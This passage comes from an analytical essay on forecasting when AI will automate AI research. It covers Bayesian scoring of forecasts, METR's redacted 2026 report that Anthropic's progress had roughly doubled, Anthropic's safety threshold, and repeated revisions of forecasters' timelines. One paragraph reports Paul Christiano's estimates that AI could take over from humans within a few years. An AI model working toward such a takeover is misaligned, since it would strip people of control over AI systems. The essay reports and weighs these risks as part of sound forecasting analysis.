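If she then learns that the trend is unreliable, her probability rises to 10%, nearly five times what it was. It rises no further because 10% is the probability she already gave automation if the trend was unreliable. To think automation likely, she would need a positive reason to expect it, such as evidence that AI can already do most of the work alone.

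The probability also depends on the length of the period. A 10% chance each year would give a chance of about 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵). Cotra expected the yearly chance to rise, so she could think, without contradiction, that automation was unlikely in 2026 but more likely than not within several years.

### How little one outcome can test

Suppose one forecaster gives automation by the deadline a 2% chance and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the result favours the 2% forecaster by only

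0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09 to 1

Suppose one forecaster gives automated AI research a 2% chance of happening by a given date and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen by then, a reader who started with no preference between them should think there is a 52% chance that the 2% forecaster had the better view. If it does happen, the reader should think there is an 83% chance that the 10% forecaster had the better view, because that forecaster gave it five times the probability.

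The next table compares a 10% forecast with several others.

| Other forecast | If automation does not happen | If automation happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.11 to 1 for the 0.1% forecast | 100 to 1 for the 10% forecast |
| 2% | 1.09 to 1 for the 2% forecast | 5 to 1 for the 10% forecast |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 for the 10% forecast | 5 to 1 for the 50% forecast |
| 90% | 9 to 1 for the 10% forecast | 9 to 1 for the 90% forecast |

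A year without automated AI research is fairly strong evidence against a forecaster who called it almost certain that year, but it barely distinguishes between forecasters who called it unlikely. If one forecaster gave it a 2% chance every year and another gave it 10%, and each year were independent, it would take 19 years without automation for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by 5 to 1.

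Critics can fairly complain that a 10% forecast is hard to discredit. Events before the deadline can provide a better test. If a forecaster who gave automated AI research a 10% chance also thought there was a 40% chance that AI would greatly speed up research by the autumn, and one who gave it 2% thought there was a 20% chance of the speed-up, seeing it would favour the first forecaster by 2 to 1. That would be much stronger evidence than a missed deadline.

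### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the most detailed public evidence about such a speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

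The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

Other ways of analysing the data give different answers:

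| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |

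METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, but for a different reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the scores show a smaller change in pace. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked what he could with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

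According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index could also miss real gains. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks had not begun rising much faster, even though AI had begun to solve Millennium Prize problems.

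### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called the figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimates imply a pace about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without the AI-driven acceleration. The simplest way to get that number is to take 80% of the increase in AECI growth:

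1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster researcher does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to explain how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

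Cotra's calculation counts progress from both better algorithms and more computing. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing still contributed one, algorithms would have to contribute three. To allow for uncertainty, she assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.

Researchers also need computing to run experiments. In a common economic model that treats labour and experimental computing as equally important,

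progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

If only labour increases, a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Her result is close to the employees' twelvefold estimate, but METR has a low opinion of the polls, so the agreement adds little support. Her result also depends heavily on the assumption that the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up. If labour mattered twice as much as computing, the same speed-up in algorithms would require only 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour.

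### Why a doubled pace is not full automation

METR measured how fast people work with AI, while Cotra's milestone depends on how fast AI would work without people. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, removing the AI would cut the pace to about 59% of its present level. Full automation, by Cotra's definition, would require AI alone to sustain more than 75% of the present pace. A company could have the 1.7-fold speed-up even if its AI could achieve nothing without people.

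The same is true of a tenfold gain in labour. If AI does nine-tenths of each researcher's work almost instantly and the researcher does the rest at the usual speed, the researcher becomes about ten times as productive. But if the remaining tenth is deciding which experiments are worth running, progress would stop without the researchers.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. Employees told METR that AI mainly assists people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In early 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, according to company figures reported by Rodriguez. By August, it did about a quarter, with people supervising.

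That last figure suggests a new trend, but it doesn't rule out automation soon. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points a month, Claude would do all the work some time in 2028. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which Mowshowitz cites, makes near-full automation plausible earlier, by the end of 2027. OpenAI's figures for the reliability of its agents suggest later dates, as the previous section showed. These trends each cover no more than about a year, so they are less well supported than the time-horizon trend, whose data went back to 2019.

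With less than four weeks left, full automation by Cotra's deadline looks very unlikely. Anthropic still depended on its researchers at the end of October, and OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them that month. If the deadline passes without full automation, that will slightly favour forecasters who put its probability below 10%.

METR's report is probably more informative, and it supports the people who took automation seriously. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. However, Cotra deserves only limited credit for predicting the speed-up, because her January forecasts did not cover how much AI would accelerate research. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years,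 which suggests that she had not expected its findings either.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until AI far surpassed people. A doubled pace of progress rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but computing power could still become a limit later. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, though its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information.

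### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

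His reason is plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for its most important conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR about these conclusions, although the group as a whole believed that the pace had doubled. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He could see the redacted evidence, so his agreement offers some reassurance about it, but it is not an independent check.

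### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches the threshold for automated research if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes *or expects* the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two did before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

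On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a document for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff. It did not think the model met the threshold, but it was uncertain.

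These statements are consistent, because Mythos 5.2 is a single model and the announcement was about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic sensibly counts expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. A company that waited for clear results could take precautions too late.

The announcement is therefore a forecast, but nobody outside Anthropic can score it because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says the redactions prevented it from describing forecasts for future models, among other material.

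Small differences in measurement can also decide whether a company has crossed such a line. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report, but its uncertainty was too wide to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

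In its announcement, Anthropic said that it expected to reach a doubled pace, not that its current models had already done so. A doubled pace is also a lower standard than Cotra's milestone, so the announcement is not evidence that AI had automated Anthropic's research.

### A pilot survey from 2025

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a larger acceleration. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, progress would be three times as fast for two years, with effective compute growing as much in that time as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

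The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a sharp speedup was more likely in methods for improving models after their initial training than in the supply of computing.

The survey also asked how certain results would change these forecasts. If tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would rise only from 20% to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' would rise from 8% to 18%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected that to happen by 2027.

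Month-long projects are also central to Cotra's argument, but she suspected that AI could complete many of them by splitting them into shorter tasks. The survey specified open-ended research, which may be harder to split up than ordinary software work. A team of agents that could build a large program in pieces might therefore weaken the old time-horizon ceiling without providing the evidence that would have changed the superforecasters' minds.

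The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. Most of the experts thought such an acceleration would mean that human-level AI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

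The survey's eighteen participants are too few to represent either group, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. The survey is more useful for showing what the participants disagreed about than for its exact probabilities.

METR's later finding does not settle the survey's main question. If Anthropic made two years of ordinary progress in one, it would need to make four more years' worth in the next to fit six years into two. It would need less if progress in METR's comparison period was already faster than the 2018 to 2024 average. A threefold acceleration before 2029 would favour the experts' 20% forecast over the superforecasters' 8% by 2.5 to 1, while its absence would favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1 (0.92/0.80).

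## What repeated changes of forecast show

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. That December the group pushed back its forecast for the automation of coding by several years. During 2026 it moved its dates earlier again. By November, everyone who wrote its latest update expected SAR, the point at which AIs doing research without humans would beat the best human team, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. These changes could mean that the group responds well to evidence, or that it has no good way of telling when AI will reach a milestone.

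### The dates, milestone by milestone

Headlines about these revisions often compare dates for different milestones, so the next table lists each milestone separately. Dates are medians, and percentages are the chance of the event in the first column.

| Milestone and forecaster | April 2025 | December 2025 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, the group's model | 2027 to 2028 | 2032 | | | |
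| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | | late 2029 | mid-2028 | slightly earlier | |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | | 2032 | mid-2030 | slightly earlier | |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | | | | end of 2028 | 2027 |
| SAR, Lifland | | | | about 2030 | 2027 |
| TED-AI before 2028, the update's authors | | | | | 35% to 65% |
| Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, Greenblatt | | about 15% | about 26% | | |
| Superintelligence within a year, Christiano | | | | | about 33% |

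The coding milestone in *AI 2027* was the superhuman coder, which is slightly harder to reach than the Automated Coder that replaced it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder had been 2030, while the model's output was December 2028. So at least one of the scenario's authors already thought its dates were probably too early.

Kokotajlo went from forecasting the Automated Coder in mid-2028 to forecasting SAR in 2027. Because SAR requires more than automated coding, his forecast changed by more than the difference between those dates.

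Greenblatt made most of his revision in February 2026. He wrote on Redwood Research's blog that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had done so again. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now put the ratio at about 20.

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw a high risk of AI taking over from humans within three years and a material risk within six to 18 months.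 The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) puts the chance of a takeover at roughly a coin flip if companies build AI as fast as they can, but gives no date. These forecasts are about different events or depend on different conditions, so none is a revision of another.

### New evidence, new models and new definitions

The December 2025 revision reflected little new evidence about AI. The group attributed the shift of three to five years mainly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding, and said the modelling had changed its views more than new data had.

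Isshiki (一色, 2026), the editor of a Japanese technology site, gave a different explanation in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, saying that the new model had added physical obstacles such as power shortages, slow construction of data centres and limited chip supply. The model does allow for slower growth in computing, but the group put more weight on the change in how it modelled research. A reader of the article could easily have mistaken a change of method for news about data centres.

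The forecasters' personal judgement also affected the December dates. With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he added about a year and a half for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo felt the milestone was no more than five years away, but decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly followed the model. His next revision moved back towards those intuitions.

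Both new evidence and new judgements changed the forecast in the spring. The AI Futures Project added results for three new models and switched to METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

A rough calculation separates these two changes. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. Of the 24 months saved, faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 and the lower requirement for six to nine, depending on which change comes first. In the group's full model, his date moved by only about a year and a half. Even so, perhaps a third of the change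 came from his opinion of what Opus 4.6's abilities implied.

In August the group changed its main input from time horizons to how much AI speeds up programmers, and the dates barely moved. Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and revenue gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but he had chosen the settings for all three.

In August the group adopted the assumption that only technical limits would slow development, which could also have moved its dates. A forecaster who had previously allowed for government intervention would now give an earlier date without changing their mind about the technology. Some members had already been making this assumption, so adopting it probably had little effect.

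Changing definitions can also exaggerate a revision. Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26%. He also gave 30% for that date, but for AI R&D parity, so about a quarter of the difference between 15% and 30% comes from the change in definition.

### What sound updating requires

A forecaster who expects to raise their probability next month should raise it now. Suppose a test result is equally likely to raise someone's probability to 30% or lower it to 10%. Their probability today should be the average, 20%. If it is 15%, the result will either raise it by 15 points or lower it by 5, which is an average rise of 5 points that they could make today.

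So a sound forecaster should expect their revisions to average zero. A rise may be less likely than a fall, but then it must be correspondingly larger. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test of the size of revisions in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)²

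uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and falls to zero when the forecaster is sure either way. For a sound forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example, either result changes the probability by 10 points, so the movement is 0.1², or 0.01. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and ends at 0.21 or 0.09, which average 0.15, so it also falls by 0.01 on average. Someone whose forecasts swing widely year after year without getting closer to certainty is overreacting to something.

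Consider a forecaster who gives the same event, by the same deadline, a probability of 25%, then 10%, 20% and 60%. The movement is

0.15² + 0.10² + 0.40² = 0.1925

The forecaster has changed their mind a great deal, but their uncertainty has risen from 0.1875 at the start to 0.24.

A sound forecaster can move from 25% to 10% and then to 60%, because the rule is about averages over many forecasts. When sound forecasters reach 60%, the event happens 60% of the time. When they start from 10%, it happens only 10% of the time, so they can go on to reach 60% on at most one occasion in six. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who starts at 25% can fall to 10% at most 83% of the time. The chance of both moves is therefore at most 0.83 × 1/6, or about 14%. That is unusual enough to raise a suspicion, but anyone who looked at seven sound forecasters could expect to find about one such series.

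Median dates don't have to follow the same rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will automate research in 2027 and a 40% chance that it will do so in 2047. The median is 2027. Once the forecaster learns which date is right, the median will stay at 2027 or jump to 2047, and its expected value is 2035. So a forecaster who has made no mistake can still expect the median to move later on average. Similarly, if someone gives an event a steady 10% chance each year, their median date will stay 6.6 years away until the event happens.

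Critics who list a forecaster's changing medians should therefore convert them into probabilities first. In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance by mid-2027 and 50% by mid-2032, which implies roughly 34% by mid-2030 if the probability rose steadily in between. In the spring he raised the mid-2030 figure to 50%, so moving his median two years earlier changed that probability by about 16 points. The movement, which is the square of that change, was only 0.026, and a sound forecaster who starts at 34% could reach 50% up to 68% of the time.

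Some movement comes from indecision. Greenblatt called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" and said he had moved towards longer timelines in the past week simply by thinking about the question more. If a forecaster's stated probabilities include random errors of about five points, each revision adds around 0.005 to the expected movement, so ten revisions would add 0.05 even if the forecaster had learned nothing. Frequent updates can therefore make someone look more responsive to evidence than they are.

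### A result that the model had thought very unlikely

The November revision followed METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues had inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

A well-calibrated model should produce a forecast this far from the result about one time in 25, and a model that makes many predictions will sometimes get one very wrong. But the speed-up from AI is central to the group's timelines, so this error matters more than most. The group looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusion.

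It also used the surprising result to make its new forecast, keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median date for SAR of February 2027. The date moved later when the histories also had to show AI speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. Simpler methods that extended recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

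Selecting histories in this way treats an estimate as a fact. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times, of which AI's share would be smaller still. Suppose METR had a 70% chance of reporting what it did if AI's contribution really was 1.7 times or more, and a 10% chance if it was less. A forecaster who began at 4% should then rise to only 23%:

(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 0.23

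But forecasters don't have to believe their models. Suppose they had thought there was a 30% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 20% chance of the speed-up if it was. Their estimate would have begun at 8.8% and risen to about 40%. A forecaster who distrusts a model can reasonably change their mind more than the model alone would justify. It makes less sense to abandon the model's prediction and then rely on a date from the few simulations that remained.

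The group's view of how much AI was helping had also changed quickly. A discussion on the AI blog Second Thoughts points out that when the group graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, it put the speed-up from AI at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. In November it put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that quickly, but the early estimate may also have been too low, since both estimates depend on judgements about something nobody has measured directly.

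### Whether they should have moved sooner

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions, but told the forecasters, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He thought METR had largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

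There had been plenty of earlier signs. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that in May Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to train a better successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% by 2027. Mowshowitz adds that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In the spring, the AI Futures Project had noted that some company researchers it respected expected automated research sooner than it did. The project gave their claims only a little weight, because many other researchers expected it later.

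The rule about expected revisions makes this criticism more precise. Suppose a forecaster would give a probability of 60% if METR confirmed the companies' account and 10% if it did not. Someone who thought confirmation was 60% likely should already have given 40%. Giving 20% made sense only if confirmation seemed 20% likely. The dispute is therefore about how believable the companies were before METR's visit. They had commercial reasons to exaggerate, and employees are often poor judges of their own productivity. But by the autumn, confirmation should not have seemed very unlikely.

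Greenblatt had said in advance what would change his mind. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered Anthropic's suggestion that its new model had raised productivity fourfold. Taken straightforwardly, this would mean that the company valued its current AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they worked now. Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if that were true. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast by April.

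So he had recognised the right kind of evidence but underestimated how strong it would be. Rodriguez reports that after METR's findings he said he had been seriously wrong, and called them a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. That is a large revision, but he had named the evidence beforehand, so nobody can fairly accuse him of inventing a reason afterwards.

Christiano's explanation points to a more persistent error. He said the most obvious way he had been wrong was that AI had moved "way faster than I anticipated", and that this was already true a year earlier. Repeated surprises in one direction suggest that a forecaster is correcting too little each time. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026, but this could be chance. Three independent revisions, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way a quarter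 of the time, and the group's revision before those three had moved its dates later.

### Whether the swings make the dates worthless

Isshiki thought that *AI 2027* was close to fortune-telling, and that a simulation could hardly name the year and month of a turning point that people would recognise only afterwards. The article recommended using the forecasts for thought experiments about how to prepare.

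Opinion about AI can move more than the evidence does. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls researching a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, and says opinion reversed as he was finishing it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop", and two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at roughly the same fast rate since September 2024, and GPT-5 had been on trend even though the public judged it a flop. Wiblin knew of no progress on the obstacles people had blamed for the supposed slowdown, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job.

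This is better evidence of overreaction than the AI Futures Project's revisions, because opinion swung both ways while a broad measure of AI progress stayed on trend. It is weaker evidence against individual forecasters, because the general mood can change when different people speak up at different times. Programmers also had some reason to change their minds, since steady improvement can make an agent suddenly more useful once it fails rarely enough to finish a project alone.

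In May 2026, Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people had panicked over a single graph, METR's result for the Mythos model, although it covered only software tasks and required success only half the time. Mythos was not far off the trend on the broader Epoch index. Marcus was right that the graph could not support conclusions about general intelligence, but forecasters who revised their dates in November were relying mostly on other evidence about research inside a company.

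The AI Futures Project described many of its model's inputs as intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo wrote that he used the model because he trusted no other single method more. The group's published ranges were also much wider than its headlines implied. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so his later medians were within it or close to its edge.

That defence works better for the ranges than for the medians. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 because of a few months' evidence, and another report could move it back. Refusing to revise the date would have hidden how much it depended on future evidence, without making it more reliable.

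### Several forecasters and one report

By mid-November, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Christiano and Cotra had all expressed alarm about how soon AI might automate its own development. Each had cited METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent conclusions would be. Mother Jones notes that four METR researchers produced the report, and outsiders cannot see most of their key evidence. If those researchers misjudged it, the forecasters who relied on them would all be wrong in the same direction.

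Suppose a reader gives some milestone a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report that is four times as likely if the milestone is near raises this to even odds, or 50%. If the reader then treats five forecasters' reactions as five separate reports of the same strength, the odds become

(1/4) × 4⁵ = 256 to 1

The reader is now more than 99% sure, although there is only one report.

The reactions are still worth something. These people know the subject, and each could have found a flaw in the report's reasoning and said so. If each person's agreement is 1.2 times as likely when the report is right, five agreements together with the report give

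(1/4) × 4 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 to 1

That is about 71%. Even this is generous, because the 1.2s are not independent either.

The forecasters had influenced each other long before the report. In August, Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in programmers' speed-up than he otherwise would have, partly because he respected Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Such ties are common in a small field and don't make anyone's judgement worse, but they make agreement among forecasters less surprising.

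Their models overlap as well. Until August, the AI Futures Project based its coding forecasts mainly on METR's time horizons. In February, METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, in which one of its researchers, Kwa (2026), presented a simpler model based on the AI Futures Project's. METR's date of about 2032 was close to Lifland's at the time, but the two organisations had not reached it separately.

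Some of the evidence in November was more independent. Christiano said that both METR's report and AI's results in mathematics and computer science had changed his mind, and anyone can check the proofs behind those results. Tadepalli's check of the faster pace used public data. Naam analysed OpenAI and Google figures, which also do not depend on METR's access to Anthropic, and took them as evidence against very short timelines.

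## How much weight to give a timeline forecast

Suppose that in March 2026 someone had to decide whether to prepare for full automation of AI research by the end of the year, and knew that Cotra put the chance at 10%. They could have weighed her forecast in seven steps:

1. Fix the milestone and the date.
2. Find the forecaster's scored record on the questions nearest to this one.
3. Discount that record for luck.
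4. Discount it again for the distance between those questions and this one.
5. Check for sources and interests that the forecaster shares with others.
6. Combine the forecast with other people's.
7. Compare the result with the cost of acting.

### Fixing the milestone and the date

Cotra's 10% forecast is for full automation, which she defines in a way that allows progress to slow by up to a quarter when a company dismisses its technical staff. In March, on Planned Obsolescence, she described the same 10% as the chance that AI would do all the research with "no humans necessary". Taken literally, that is a harder milestone, and anyone who cares about it should start from a probability below 10%.

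Dates need the same care. In the spring, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%. A constant monthly chance would imply about 8% by the end of 2026, but he presumably expected the monthly chance to rise, so his figure for 2026 would have been lower.

Some forecasts don't state a probability, so they can't be averaged with forecasts that do. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to work out how sure the company was. Phrases such as "we expect" suggested more than 50%, but not all of the company's statements did. The post predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027.

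A median date on its own is also hard to use. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) compared rain forecasts for Europe from a single run of a weather model with probabilities calculated from many runs. The single-run forecast was no more useful than knowing how often it usually rains for people whose precautions cost very little or very much compared with the damage. The probabilities helped a much wider range of people. Someone deciding about 2026 likewise needs the probability for 2026, which a median of 2030 doesn't supply.

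### Turning a record into a weight

The nearest scored questions for Cotra are those in AI Digest's survey and the inputs to her 2020 report. Kokotajlo also has an older record, a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like* that predicted the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right. Two events happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. This is impressive over five years, but it is a sympathetic judgment of a narrative rather than a score. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*.

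A forecaster's record predicts their average accuracy much better than the accuracy of a single forecast, such as an AI timeline. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that people's accuracy in one season of a forecasting tournament correlated at about 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts in that season. Past accuracy therefore accounted for about half of the variation between people (0.70²), but less than 2% of the variation between individual forecasts.

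A standard way to account for skill is to weight each forecast by 1 divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose each standard deviation of skill makes a forecaster's typical error 20% smaller. Cotra's forecast is 10%, and an average entrant in AI Digest's survey says 2%. After the discount for luck, Cotra's estimated advantage in skill is 1.2 standard deviations, but the reader must guess how much of it carries over to automated research.

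| How much of her advantage carries over | Cotra's weight | Weighted average of 10% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.0% |
| A fifth | 53% | 6.2% |
| Half | 57% | 6.5% |
| All | 63% | 7.0% |

If half carries over, finishing third among 413 people raises the answer by half a percentage point. The 20% is a guess, but doubling it would raise the answer only to 7.2%. Whether the reader has heard of the person who says 2% affects the answer far more.

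### Comparing experts with superforecasters

Groups can have records too. For the four AI results in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures put the experts' probability at 2.3 times the superforecasters' for MATH, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for the Mathematical Olympiad. If the results were independent, the reader could multiply these ratios:

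2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who initially favored neither group would then be more than 98% sure that the experts had the better view of AI progress.

The results were not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they reflect a single surprise, the evidence is closer to one typical ratio, the geometric mean:

65^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

That makes the reader only 74% sure. With a correlation of 0.3 between the questions, four results provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and the ratio is roughly 9 to 1.

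These figures are for groups, and no single expert or superforecaster may have given all four. A superforecaster who gave the MATH result a 40% chance did better on that question than the experts as a group, and shouldn't lose credit because of other superforecasters' forecasts.

Distance weakens the evidence again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that understanding benchmarks helps with forecasting automated research, and that otherwise neither group has an advantage. The reader's confidence in the experts falls to

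0.5 × 74% + 0.5 × 50% = 62%

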